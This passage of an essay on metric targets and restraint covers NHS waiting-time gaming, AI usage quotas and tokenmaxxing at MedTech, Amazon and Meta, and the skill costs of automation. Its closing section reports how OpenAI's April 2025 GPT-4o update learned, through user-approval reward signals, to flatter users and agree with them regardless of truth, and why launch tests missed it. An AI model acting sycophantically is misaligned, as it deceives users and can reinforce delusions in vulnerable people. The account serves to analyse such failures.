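| Deaths within 30 days, heart attacks | 2.1 percentage points lower |

The comparison with Wales gave a similar result. Besley and colleagues estimate that the 18-, 15- and 12-month targets eliminated waits beyond those limits at a typical English trust. The 9-month target cut the number of patients waiting between 9 and 12 months by 67 per cent. According to Bevan and Hood, hardly anyone on an English list in March 2003 had waited more than a year, compared with 10 per cent of patients on Scottish lists and 16 per cent on Welsh lists.

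Hospitals also gamed the targets. Propper and colleagues measured pressure as the share of patients on a hospital's waiting list who would breach the target unless treated within the quarter. For each extra percentage point of pressure, a hospital admitted about 40 more patients that quarter. It also removed 14 more from the list and suspended 8 more, which stopped the clock on their waiting time because they were supposedly unfit or unavailable.

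Bevan and Hood collect worse examples from the same period. A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Some emergency departments kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff could see them within four hours of arrival. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

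Gaming on this scale could explain some of the targets' apparent benefit, but not all of it. Propper and colleagues measured each wait from the decision to admit a patient to the admission, so a hospital could not shorten it by suspending the patient from the list. Hospitals also treated more people, which they could not have done by editing a list. The evidence on harm is weaker, because death rates are a crude measure of quality and these excluded patients who dropped off a list and were never treated.

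Elkomy and Cookson (2018, summarised by OHE, a health economics institute) studied 161 English hospital trusts. Trusts with shorter waits had more patients return to hospital within 28 days, but their patients also reported larger improvements in health. Some hospitals may have become more efficient while others sent people home too early.

Several conditions helped the targets work. Propper and colleagues point out that nearly everyone agreed the waits were too long, that hospitals knew the targets years ahead and could reorganise, and that budgets were growing. The growing budgets were especially important because a hospital with more money could shorten waits without taking staff from its emergency department, whereas the adviser with a ten-hour day had no extra hours. Unlike software, hospital staff also feel bound by duties that no target covers.

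Weaker targets in Scotland and Wales meant longer waits for patients. *NHS performance gap narrows across the UK*, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, reports that Scotland later improved on the indicators it managed through targets, and its waits came to match England's. In 2012/13 a typical patient waited about 170 days for a new hip or knee in Wales, compared with about 70 in England and Scotland.

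Targets have not kept waits short in England, though. The current target is for 92 per cent of patients to start treatment within 18 weeks. England has not met it for about a decade, and around 65 per cent of patients now start treatment within that time, according to Kirby (2026), in *NHS likely to fall 'a long way short' of waiting times target*.

There is also a new dispute about gaming. The health service met an interim goal of 65 per cent for 2025–26, but HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’* quotes experts who attribute most of March's improvement to a record number of cases leaving the list without a reported reason. NHS England's *Unreported Removals Summary* (2026) gives innocent explanations, such as duplicate entries and referrals to hospitals that don't offer the procedure. In a parliamentary exchange recorded in Hansard's *Waiting Lists* (2026), a minister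 replied that over 85 per cent of removals follow treatment or other care, and that unreported removals had been below pre-pandemic levels since the pandemic ended.

Checking a hospital waiting list for errors is useful. But BBC News reports in *Hospital treatments failing to meet demand, say experts* that hospitals have received payments based on how many patients they remove from the list. The payments give hospitals a reason to remove doubtful cases as well as clear ones, which makes a shorter list weaker evidence of shorter waits.

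### How soon the damage shows

An organisation that spots harm quickly can optimise without restraint and correct its mistakes. For example, Besley and colleagues found that hospitals first met the English waiting-time targets partly by treating the longest-waiting patients and leaving newer ones to wait. This made the average wait up to a month longer in the first two years than it would otherwise have been, but the effect had gone by the fourth year. Propper and colleagues, who looked at urgent cases and complications, found no evidence of such reordering.

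Anyone could see that problem in the quarterly count of people on the lists, but falsified lists were harder to detect. The National Audit Office's *Inappropriate adjustments to NHS waiting lists* covers nine trusts that had improperly altered theirs. According to Bevan and Hood, three had done so for about three years or more, and five cases came to light only after outside pressure. The auditors also wanted to stop trusts from putting confidentiality clauses in severance agreements, since the clauses could keep former staff from saying what they knew.

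Official figures can even improve while an independent measure still shows a gap. In 2004/05, official data showed that 96 per cent of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had.

The damage from a target can also appear long after its early success. The share of life-threatening calls that ambulances reached within eight minutes rose sharply once this measure affected star ratings in 2002–03. Years later, Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* described services sending several vehicles to the same call to be sure of meeting the target, then standing down one in four vehicles before they arrived. Patients in less urgent need, whose calls had no target, sometimes waited several hours.

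Optimising first and correcting later is reasonable if someone independent regularly measures the harm. Few organisations have the loss of skills measured this way.

### When the software is better than the people

The time it takes to rebuild a skill matters only if the skill is worth having, and people often overestimate their own judgement. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. In 2000 Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies and found that the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Clinicians were substantially better in only 6 to 16 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

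Bail decisions are a more recent example. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at liberty, largely by predicting what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm to make that prediction. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done, so the researchers relied on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random. Lenient judges release people whom stricter judges would have jailed, and the researchers could use records to see how those people behaved.

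In one simulation, following the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. It could also reduce racial disparities at the same time. Mullainathan, one of the researchers, has written elsewhere that judges treat similar defendants very differently, and that the same judge's decisions vary from day to day.

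In some tests, people predict almost as well as algorithms. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend. They were right 62 per cent of the time, and a widely used commercial tool was right 65 per cent of the time. But the paper also reports that when the experiment was repeated, algorithms did better than people on other sets of defendants. The gap was particularly large when people didn't find out immediately whether each answer was right, which is feedback that judges seldom get.

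An organisation that keeps people making predictions of this kind, when software makes them better, is probably harming those it serves. The case for human judgement is stronger when deciding what the software should predict. Kleinberg and colleagues note that judges may care about more than the algorithm predicts, such as violent crime or racial fairness, and that the gains depend on specifying those goals. The hospital software accurately predicted patients' future cost, which was the wrong basis for ranking them.

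Jemielniak, in *The Optimization Trap*, bases a general theory on this distinction. *Thin* rationality means choosing the best option for a fixed goal. *Rich* rationality includes noticing when a case doesn't fit its category, reframing a problem, and asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. Jemielniak argues that AI often improves the first and erodes the second in four ways:

- It replaces goals with measurable targets.
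- People defer to its recommendations, even against other evidence.
- It strips away the circumstances that make a case unusual. Jemielniak's example is an automated welfare system that required a fixed address and so refused homeless people who qualified for help.
- Its precise answers discourage people from questioning the premises behind them.

Jemielniak draws on the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people in organisations never have enough information to find the best option, so they sensibly settle for one that is good enough. On that view, stopping at nine-minute calls could be rational.

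The theory identifies real risks, but Jemielniak does not measure how often AI makes an organisation's decisions worse. The theory also compares software with human judgement at its best. Doctors corrected little of the bias in the hospital software, and researchers with independent data later found it. An organisation should therefore preserve its ability to check its software's goals and results, which takes fewer people than having them make every decision they used to make.

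The case for using software can be strong even if the software weakens a skill, as in colonoscopy. Numerous trials have found that AI helps doctors detect more adenomas, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds*. In 2023, Hassan and colleagues combined 21 randomised trials and found that doctors detected at least one adenoma in 44.0 per cent of examinations with AI and 35.9 per cent without.

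Suppose the Polish decline is real, so that doctors who get used to the software lose 6 points whenever it is off. If the software adds 8 points when it is on, the clinic gains overall unless it is off for more than 8/14, or 57 per cent, of examinations. The gain is smaller if, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect, the unassisted doctors in some trials had already lost skill. If they had lost the full 6 points, the software adds only 2 points to what doctors could do before they used it, and the limit falls to 2/8, or 25 per cent. Software that fails in one examination in a hundred is well worth using on either assumption.

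A clinic has no good reason to keep the software from most of its patients. That would change if assisted detection really fell below its original level, as the unadjusted Polish figures suggest, or if the extra adenomas were mostly harmless. Keeping some examinations unassisted would help the clinic find out whether either is true.

### Caution as a cover for inertia

People who benefit from the status quo can use the language of restraint to defend it. Scotland's government described its approach to hospitals as professionally led, and waits there grew longer. Wales increased health spending about as fast as England but did not see a similar improvement. Besley and colleagues conclude that Welsh hospitals could absorb the extra money without giving patients much in return, partly because people in the health service believed that failing hospitals got more funding. A Welsh manager could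 have sincerely argued that hard targets distort care, but that would not have shortened patients' waits.

A proposal for restraint may also be partly an attempt to protect jobs. If the charity's advisers propose keeping half of all calls free of software, they are probably thinking of both the tenants and their own jobs. Protecting jobs can be a decent thing for an employer to do, but it is a separate aim and needs its own justification. If ten practised advisers are enough to handle eviction hearings and check the software, a plan to keep forty has to be justified on other grounds.

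The opposite bias is also common. In a 1991 paper, *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, the organisation theorist James March distinguished *exploitation*, refining what an organisation already does, from *exploration*, trying things whose value is unknown. Exploitation brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so an organisation that repeats whatever has just worked will explore less and less, even if this harms it in the long run.

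March illustrated part of the problem with a computer simulation. Members of an organisation learn its shared beliefs, and the organisation improves those beliefs by learning from members whose own beliefs are more accurate. When members adopted the shared beliefs quickly, the organisation knew less in the end, because their differences disappeared before it could learn from them. If every new adviser follows the script from the first day, the charity loses its chance to discover a better way of handling a call.

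March also warned that organisations that only explore put resources into experiments without getting much benefit. Merely refusing to change does not count as exploration. Although the simulation is not evidence about real organisations, March's argument helps explain why budgets give a precise figure for the savings from automation but often omit the possible loss. The losses from restraint can also look larger at first than they turn out to be, as in Facebook's trial of fewer notifications. An organisation can correct for both biases by writing down what it expects to lose through restraint, which capability the restraint protects, and what result would end it.

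### A worked decision

Suppose the charity is deciding how many of its letters to landlords to automate. Automating all of them saves £100,000 a year, but each year there is a probability *p* that the law changes, the software keeps citing the old rules, and nobody left at the charity notices. The charity then loses £800,000 compensating tenants and rebuilding a team. Automating only half the letters saves £50,000 a year, and the advisers who still write the other half discover the problem in time to prevent the loss.

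Full automation is worth 10 − 80*p* a year on average, and half automation is worth 5. Half automation is therefore better when 80*p* is more than 5, which happens when *p* is above 6.25 per cent.

| Probability of the loss (*p*) | Full automation | Half automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.4 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 2 | 5 |
| 15% | −2 | 5 |

The result depends heavily on whether the charity could undo the damage. If it could rehire its former advisers and limit the loss to 20, half automation would be better only when *p* was above 5/20, or 25 per cent. If the loss were below 5, full automation would be better however high *p* was.

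It also depends on what the charity learns from the half it keeps. Suppose the advisers who write letters by hand never see the software's letters and so discover nothing. If automating half the letters leaves the chance and size of the loss unchanged, it is worth 5 − 80*p*, which is 5 less than full automation. If it also halves the loss, it is worth 5 − 40*p*, half the value of full automation. In both cases, full automation is better whenever it is worth doing, and when it isn't, the charity should automate nothing.

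In practice, the advisers might not notice in time. If the probability that they do is *q*, half automation is worth 5 − 80*p*(1 − *q*). It beats full automation when *p* is above 6.25 per cent divided by *q*, and no automation when *p* is below 6.25 per cent divided by (1 − *q*). With an 80 per cent chance of noticing in time, half automation is the best of the three when *p* is between about 8 and 31 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance or less, it is never the best. The charity should therefore have its advisers read a sample of the software's letters, which may do more good than writing extra letters by hand.

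*p* is the hardest number to obtain. Formal results on proxies show that too much optimisation can do harm, but this probability can't be derived from them for a particular charity. The charity can't reliably estimate it from its own record either. If *p* were 6.25 per cent, the charity would still have a 72 per cent chance of going five years without a loss. It would need about 47 loss-free years to show with 95 per cent confidence that *p* was lower than that, so it would do better to ask several dozen similar organisations about the past year. A rough estimate can be enough, since a manager who thinks the risk is one in five doesn't need to know whether it is really one in six.

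The calculation also treats a loss of 80 as exactly eight times as bad as a loss of 10. If the charity has only 60 in reserve, a loss of 80 would force it to close, so it should hold back even when the probability of that loss is lower than the calculation requires. But some flaws are either present from the start or never develop. If a year at half automation would reliably reveal such a flaw and none appears, the charity should automate the rest, because staying at half would cost it 5 a year for no benefit.

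### Conditions for restraint and for full optimisation

| Feature of the decision | Favours restraint | Favours full optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| What the metric omits | Something essential that is hard to measure | Little, or things that other measures cover |
| Starting point | Unmeasured work is already scarce | Measured work is badly neglected |
| Resources | Fixed, so measured work displaces other work | Growing, or easy to expand |
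| When harm shows | After months or years | Within days or weeks |
| Reversing the harm | Requires people or trust that are hard to regain | Requires only a change of settings |
| Human skill | People catch errors that the software misses | Software does better, and people can check its results |
| Cost of holding back | Small, and the organisation bears it | Large, or falls on people in need |

Call routing belongs in the right-hand column on almost every count. A bad routing rule produces complaints within a day, and a supervisor can reverse it in minutes. Conversations about eviction belong mostly in the left-hand column. Letters to landlords fall in between, and the charity can reasonably automate half of them for a year if its advisers check what the software writes.

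## Lowering or removing a target

Automating only half the letters limits what software does. When the pressure comes from a target that managers have set for their staff, they can relieve it more directly by lowering or dropping the target. Some of the best evidence comes from companies that set targets for how much their employees use AI. These companies want better or faster work, but a tool's contribution is hard to measure, so they count the questions employees type or the *tokens* they use, which are the small chunks of text that an AI model processes. Technology workers call running up such a count for its own sake *tokenmaxxing*.

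### A quota of 200 queries a month

In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large Chinese medical device maker under the pseudonym MedTech Corp. On 1 March 2025 the company gave about 5,000 employees outside production an AI assistant that could search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. By the end of the month, only 14.8 per cent of these employees had tried it.

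On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all of them to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who fell short would get a formal warning the first time and, after that, a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay.

The order did get people started. The share who had sent at least one query reached 46 per cent by the end of April and 59.1 per cent by the end of June. The company imposed the quota everywhere at once, so there is no comparison group, and some people would have tried the tool eventually. But a rise of 31 percentage points in one month, after such a slow start, is hard to explain without the quota. Even so, two in five employees had still not sent a query after three months of the policy, and sending one query does not show that someone uses the assistant in everyday work.

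### Signs that people are filling a quota

The company's logs contained the text and time of every query, so the researchers could see how people reached 200. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12 per cent sent exactly 200 queries and 95 per cent sent no more than 220. Economists call such a pile-up at a threshold *bunching*. If every one of these people had needed the assistant about 200 times a month, with the needs arising at random, fewer than 3 per cent would have sent exactly 200 queries.

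Use also surged before the deadline. Each workday in the first half of the month accounted for about 3 per cent of the month's queries, while each of the last few workdays accounted for 7 to 8 per cent.

The text of the queries was the most direct evidence. Gong and colleagues counted a query as repeated if the same employee had already sent exactly the same words that month. They also used a language model to classify whether each query related to the employee's job, and its classifications agreed well with those of three people on a sample of 1,000. Under the 200 quota, 31 per cent of queries were repeated or off-task.

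Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Bunching shows that the quota determined when people stopped, but their 200 queries may still have been useful. Some work piles up at the end of the month, and people sometimes repeat a question to get a better answer. The signs are more convincing together, especially if they change when the target does. When MedTech later halved the quota, the bunching moved from 200 to 100 and the month-end surge shrank, although the assistant had not changed.

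The 31 per cent figure probably underestimates the padding. The test for repetition missed old queries in which an employee had changed one word, and the model classified a query as work-related if it contained even one term from the employee's field.

An earlier case note on the company, *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), reports that employees' query counts clustered at the announced target of 200, even though the company warned only those who sent fewer than 180. Employees may not have known about this margin or may not have trusted it.

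### What happened when the company halved the quota

Branches reported that employees found 200 queries time-consuming and hard to produce. Headquarters judged the quota too demanding and cut it to 100 in July 2025, without looking at what employees had been asking. It had announced the original quota in a formal notice but sent the cut as a memo, which some branches took as guidance and did not apply until they had further confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July and eight more by December. The other 15 were still enforcing 200 at the end of the year. The assistant's screen showed employees how many queries they had sent but not how many they needed, so they relied on their branch for the quota.

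This was bad luck for the staff of those 15 branches, but it gave the researchers a comparison. Like Propper and colleagues with English and Scottish hospitals, they took the change in the branches that switched and subtracted the change over the same months in branches that still required 200, a method called *difference-in-differences*. They did this for all branches and months at once with the equation

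Y = α + λ + β · L + ε

Y is an employee's number of queries in a given month. α is a constant for each employee, which absorbs lasting differences between people, and λ is a constant for each month, which absorbs changes common to the whole company. L is 1 if the employee's branch has switched to the lower quota and 0 if it has not, so β is the effect of switching. ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. About 44,000 monthly records gave these estimates:

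| Monthly outcome per employee | Effect of the lower quota | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to +7.5 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | about +1% to +15% |

Total use fell by 30 per cent of its average, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for nine-tenths of the fall. The fall in other work-related queries was not statistically significant, but there may still have been a loss. Before the cut, employees in the branches that later switched sent about 63 such queries a month, so the confidence interval includes a loss of more than a fifth. When the researchers let each branch follow its own trend over time, the estimated loss grew to 8.7 queries and was borderline significant.

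The small average change also hides two large ones in opposite directions. Gong and colleagues separated employees who had sent between 180 and 220 queries in at least one month under the old quota from everyone else:

| Employees | All queries | Repeated or off-task | Other work-related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had been close to 200 | −59 | −39 | −20 |
| Everyone else | +1 | −13 | +14 |

People who had been filling the old quota dropped 20 apparently useful queries a month along with the padding. Some of these queries may have been padding that looked like work, and others may have been real uses that the company lost. The rise among everyone else may have come partly from people who had thought 200 was out of reach but found the lower quota manageable. First use also rose briefly when branches switched, so the cut does not seem to have discouraged beginners.

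The lower quota of 100 still affected how people used the assistant. Among those who used it, 11 per cent stopped at exactly 100, and 18 per cent of queries were still repeated or off-task. But a quarter went past 110, whereas only 5 per cent had gone past 220 under the old rule, so the quota was constraining fewer people.

### How far to trust the rise in sales

The rise in sales suggests that the higher quota was harming the business as well as wasting queries. This fits the two-task model, in which rewarding measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

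If saved time explained the whole 7 per cent gain, it would have to amount to about 11 hours in a 160-hour month. The sales staff sent about 30 fewer queries a month, so each query would have had to take 22 minutes, which is a long time to spend retyping a question. A gain of 1 per cent, the bottom of the interval, would need only about three minutes per query.

The study's own correlations also suggest a smaller effect. In months when a salesperson sent one more repeated or off-task query, sales were about 0.025 per cent lower. At that rate, 28 fewer such queries would correspond to a rise of only 0.7 per cent, a tenth of the estimate. The estimate may be larger because lost time reduces sales more in the last week of the month, when salespeople may be trying to close deals, or because staff were happier. Gong and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

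The sales figures cover more than 500 people but only eight branches, which are too few to judge chance variation well, although leaving out any one branch made little difference to the estimate. Branches also decided when to switch, and those that passed on the news promptly may have had better managers. Use and sales had followed similar paths in both groups before the switch, and the method removes any constant advantage the prompt branches had, but it cannot rule out that a manager changed something else in the same month.

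This evidence comes from one company and includes no performance figures for its engineers or office staff. No branch abolished the quota, so the study cannot show whether having no quota would have been better than a quota of 100, or whether people would have kept using the assistant without one.

### Amazon's leaderboard

Amazon wanted more than 80 per cent of its software developers to use AI every week. In early 2026 it began tracking token use on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, citing the *Financial Times*. Some employees responded by having AI agents do unnecessary tasks. Amazon had told staff that the counts would not affect performance reviews, but several said they thought managers were watching anyway (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*).

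One of these leaderboards, Kirorank, scored staff on their activity on Kiro, Amazon's AI platform for developers. Amazon shut it down on 29 May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon said in an internal announcement that it did so because the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Employees told 404 Media that they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost, and one admitted to cheating after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that the tool had been created with "good intentions" and asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*.

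Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* quotes an Amazon spokesperson who described Kirorank as an unapproved trial version that employees had built. Amazon also told the outlet that it did not track employees' AI use as a performance metric and monitored tokens only to understand cost and efficiency.

In October the company gave its engineers fuller guidance in a memo, which Terkowitz (2026) published on Amazon's website as *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. Amazon's senior engineers wrote that it is best to judge people by long-term outcomes, but that these arrive late and are hard to measure or separate from other trends. Some teams had therefore counted tokens, adoption of AI tools or changes to code. The engineers called these metrics "deeply flawed" and warned that they could raise costs and add needless complexity "if used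 as a target instead of a measure".

They still kept the metrics, arguing that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter". That may be true at Amazon, but it may be because strong teams adopt new tools first. If so, pushing other teams to use more tokens would not make them stronger. The correlation can also disappear once people start padding their usage. At MedTech, the total number of queries was not significantly related to sales. Repeated and off-task queries were associated with lower sales, and other work-related queries with higher sales, so the total hid both patterns.

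The memo gives more careful advice on how to use the counts. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes two checks for managers. They should find out why the lightest users, around the 10th percentile, use AI so little, and whether the output of the heaviest users, around the 90th, has risen to match their use. An engineer whose work does not benefit from current tools should document why, because this is "a finding, not a failing".

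Checking the heaviest users is a sensible way to catch padding, since it compares the count with something else. Checking the lightest users is riskier, because someone will always be in the bottom tenth, however much AI everyone uses, and an engineer who would rather not explain this to a manager can avoid it by running a few pointless tasks. Much depends on whether managers really accept "it doesn't help with my work" as an answer.

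The guidance also leaves the stakes unclear. It allows engineers to use the metrics "with care and judgement" when thinking about their careers and their organisation's performance. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) points out that the memo does not specify whether the metrics count in formal reviews or promotions. An engineer who wants a promotion may well try to score well on them in case they do.

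Tilo also reports that Amazon has adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks whether engineers regularly use AI to write useful code, rather than how many tokens they use. This should be harder to inflate, because someone has to use the code. But it still measures AI use, so an engineer who writes good code without AI would score badly.

### Meta's leaderboard and the layoffs lawsuit

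A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models. It tracked token use across the company's more than 85,000 employees, displayed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reported that total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that some employees had left AI agents running for hours to raise their counts. The top user used 281 billion tokens, which could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million.

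A ranking encourages a different kind of waste from a quota. A MedTech employee who wanted to satisfy the rule could stop at 200, and nearly everyone did. On a leaderboard, people have to use more than the next person to stay ahead, so they have no natural place to stop, and bunching won't reveal padding. A few people with enormous totals would be a better warning sign, although some of them may be doing valuable work. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, has said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is five to ten times more productive. Even if that is right, other engineers would not necessarily become more productive by spending as much.

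The Claudeonomics leaderboard came down in April 2026, two days after the news site The Information revealed it. A message on the page attributed the removal to the leak of its data, and Meta said that the employee had removed it without being asked. After the public contest ended, the company reportedly kept a separate, official dashboard of software engineers' token use.

In July, 26 Meta employees sued the company over its plan to lay off about 8,000 people. According to *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026), they allege that Meta chose whom to dismiss partly by using token-usage dashboards, keystroke records and algorithmically assisted performance rankings. All 26 had taken medical, parental or family leave, during which they could not add to their token counts. Meta replied that the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI,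 made the decisions.

The reply leaves open whether those people looked at token counts. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the judge declined to block the layoffs but flagged "serious questions". Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* adds that the court ordered Meta to explain how it had selected four plaintiffs on work visas. The allegation about token counts remains unproven, but employees who have read about it have a reason to keep their counts up, whatever their managers promise.

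### Choosing what to do with the count

Lowering a target makes most sense when the target does some good but is too high. MedTech's quota got people to try the assistant, and halving it removed mostly padding. A far lower quota might have worked about as well from the start, since people who need a push to try a tool don't need to be made to use it 200 times a month. Nobody has tested this, and with a very low quota people might give up before they had learned anything. A company that lowers a target also has to make sure its staff know, which a third of MedTech's branches failed to do.

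A ranking has no level to lower, so the nearest equivalent is to remove it. Amazon's case suggests that removing a ranking may not be enough if other pressure remains. The employee who cheated after a manager's complaint could have received the same complaint without a leaderboard, and the company kept its goal of weekly use. No study like the one at MedTech seems to have tracked what Amazon's staff did after Kirorank closed.

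The argument against removing every incentive is that people are slow to change how they work. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't try something new without an incentive. MedTech's first month supports this. But the quota led even employees who had tried the assistant before the quota existed to pad their usage, and they sent about 38 fewer repeated or off-task queries a month after the cut. A company could probably drop the requirement for such employees once they have learned the tool.

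If a company hides individual counts only from colleagues, the contest for titles ends, but anyone worried about a manager's opinion has as much reason to pad their count as before. To remove that worry, the company has to hide individual counts from managers as well. It can still give the finance department team totals, which are enough for watching costs.

Keeping a token count as a signal, as Amazon says it wants to, preserves the most information. A sudden rise in a team's token use may reveal a useful new method or a badly configured agent. This approach works only if employees believe the number will not be used against them, and Amazon's assurance about performance reviews did not convince everyone. A written rule against using the count in decisions about pay, promotion and layoffs would be more credible than general advice to use judgement, particularly if employees could see the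 evidence behind decisions about them.

The charity faces this choice with its software for drafting letters to landlords. It could require each adviser to try the software on five real letters in the first month, have a colleague read the results, and announce from the start that the requirement will end after that month. Five letters are enough to get started and few enough for the colleague to read, so padding would be easy to spot. If the advisers stop using the software in the second month, the managers should ask them why before bringing back a quota, because the drafts may be poor.

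## Stopping a launch when the numbers look good

MedTech learned that its quota was too high only after enforcing it for three months. A company with hundreds of millions of users can do a lot of harm in that time, so it may have to act on a warning before launch, even when the measurements look good and only a few testers are uneasy. OpenAI faced this decision in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It launched the update but began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right.

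### How the model learned to flatter

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem published a week after the launch, gives the fullest account of the training. To update ChatGPT, OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it to imitate good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning to raise the model's reward, which combines signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The weights OpenAI chooses for these signals determine what the model gives up when two of them conflict.

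The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also changed the model's memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

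Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose a user describes a bad business idea, and the combined reward for an honest answer is 0.2 higher than for a flattering one. Three changes to the training each reduce this lead by 0.08. A team that tests the changes separately sees no problem, because the honest answer still leads by 0.12 each time. When all three are applied, the flattering answer leads by 0.04, and training starts to favour it.

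The exact cause is less certain than this example suggests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin, who blamed unintended effects of the *system message*, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to conversations that users liked.

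OpenAI had relied on users' preferences before April. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a set of notes by ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal article on how the company trained GPT-4o with the results of head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these signals did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. But users liked the model, and engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

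### Good results and uneasy testers

The results of OpenAI's offline tests of the update, which used fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. The company's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

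OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen users and compare the results. One version, known internally as HH, did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the team running ChatGPT.

The remaining check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some thought the model was slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But the newspaper's sources say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.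 Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. In that case, OpenAI had no reliable way to get the team's warning to the people making the decision.

Despite the testers' doubts, OpenAI launched the model because the results were good and the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) agreed. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's own, he wrote that the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results outweigh the vibe checks. This is easier to see in hindsight. Testers may also have felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine, and one correct warning does not show how often such warnings are right.

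The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users began complaining immediately, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system message, which required no retraining. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on a later model, notes that such changes are easy to make but affect a model's answers less than training does. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday afternoon, according to Fortune, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the rollback was complete for free users and would probably be complete for paying users later that day.

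The previous version, GG, had some of the same problem. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic. But GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further. OpenAI had bundled many changes into each update, so it could not remove the flattery without removing the improvements too.

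### What a test of 10,000 conversations misses

Suppose that a new version of a chatbot does serious harm in one conversation in 2,000. In an A/B test with 10,000 conversations, the harm would occur about five times. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them had one conversation with the new version, the harm would occur about 250,000 times.

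Five bad conversations in 10,000 hardly affect the average. If the new version raises users' approval rate from 80 to 82 per cent, it gains 200 approvals, but if all five harmed users press thumbs-down, the rate falls by only 0.05 percentage points. Some of them may press thumbs-up instead, since someone with a delusion may be grateful to a chatbot that affirms it.

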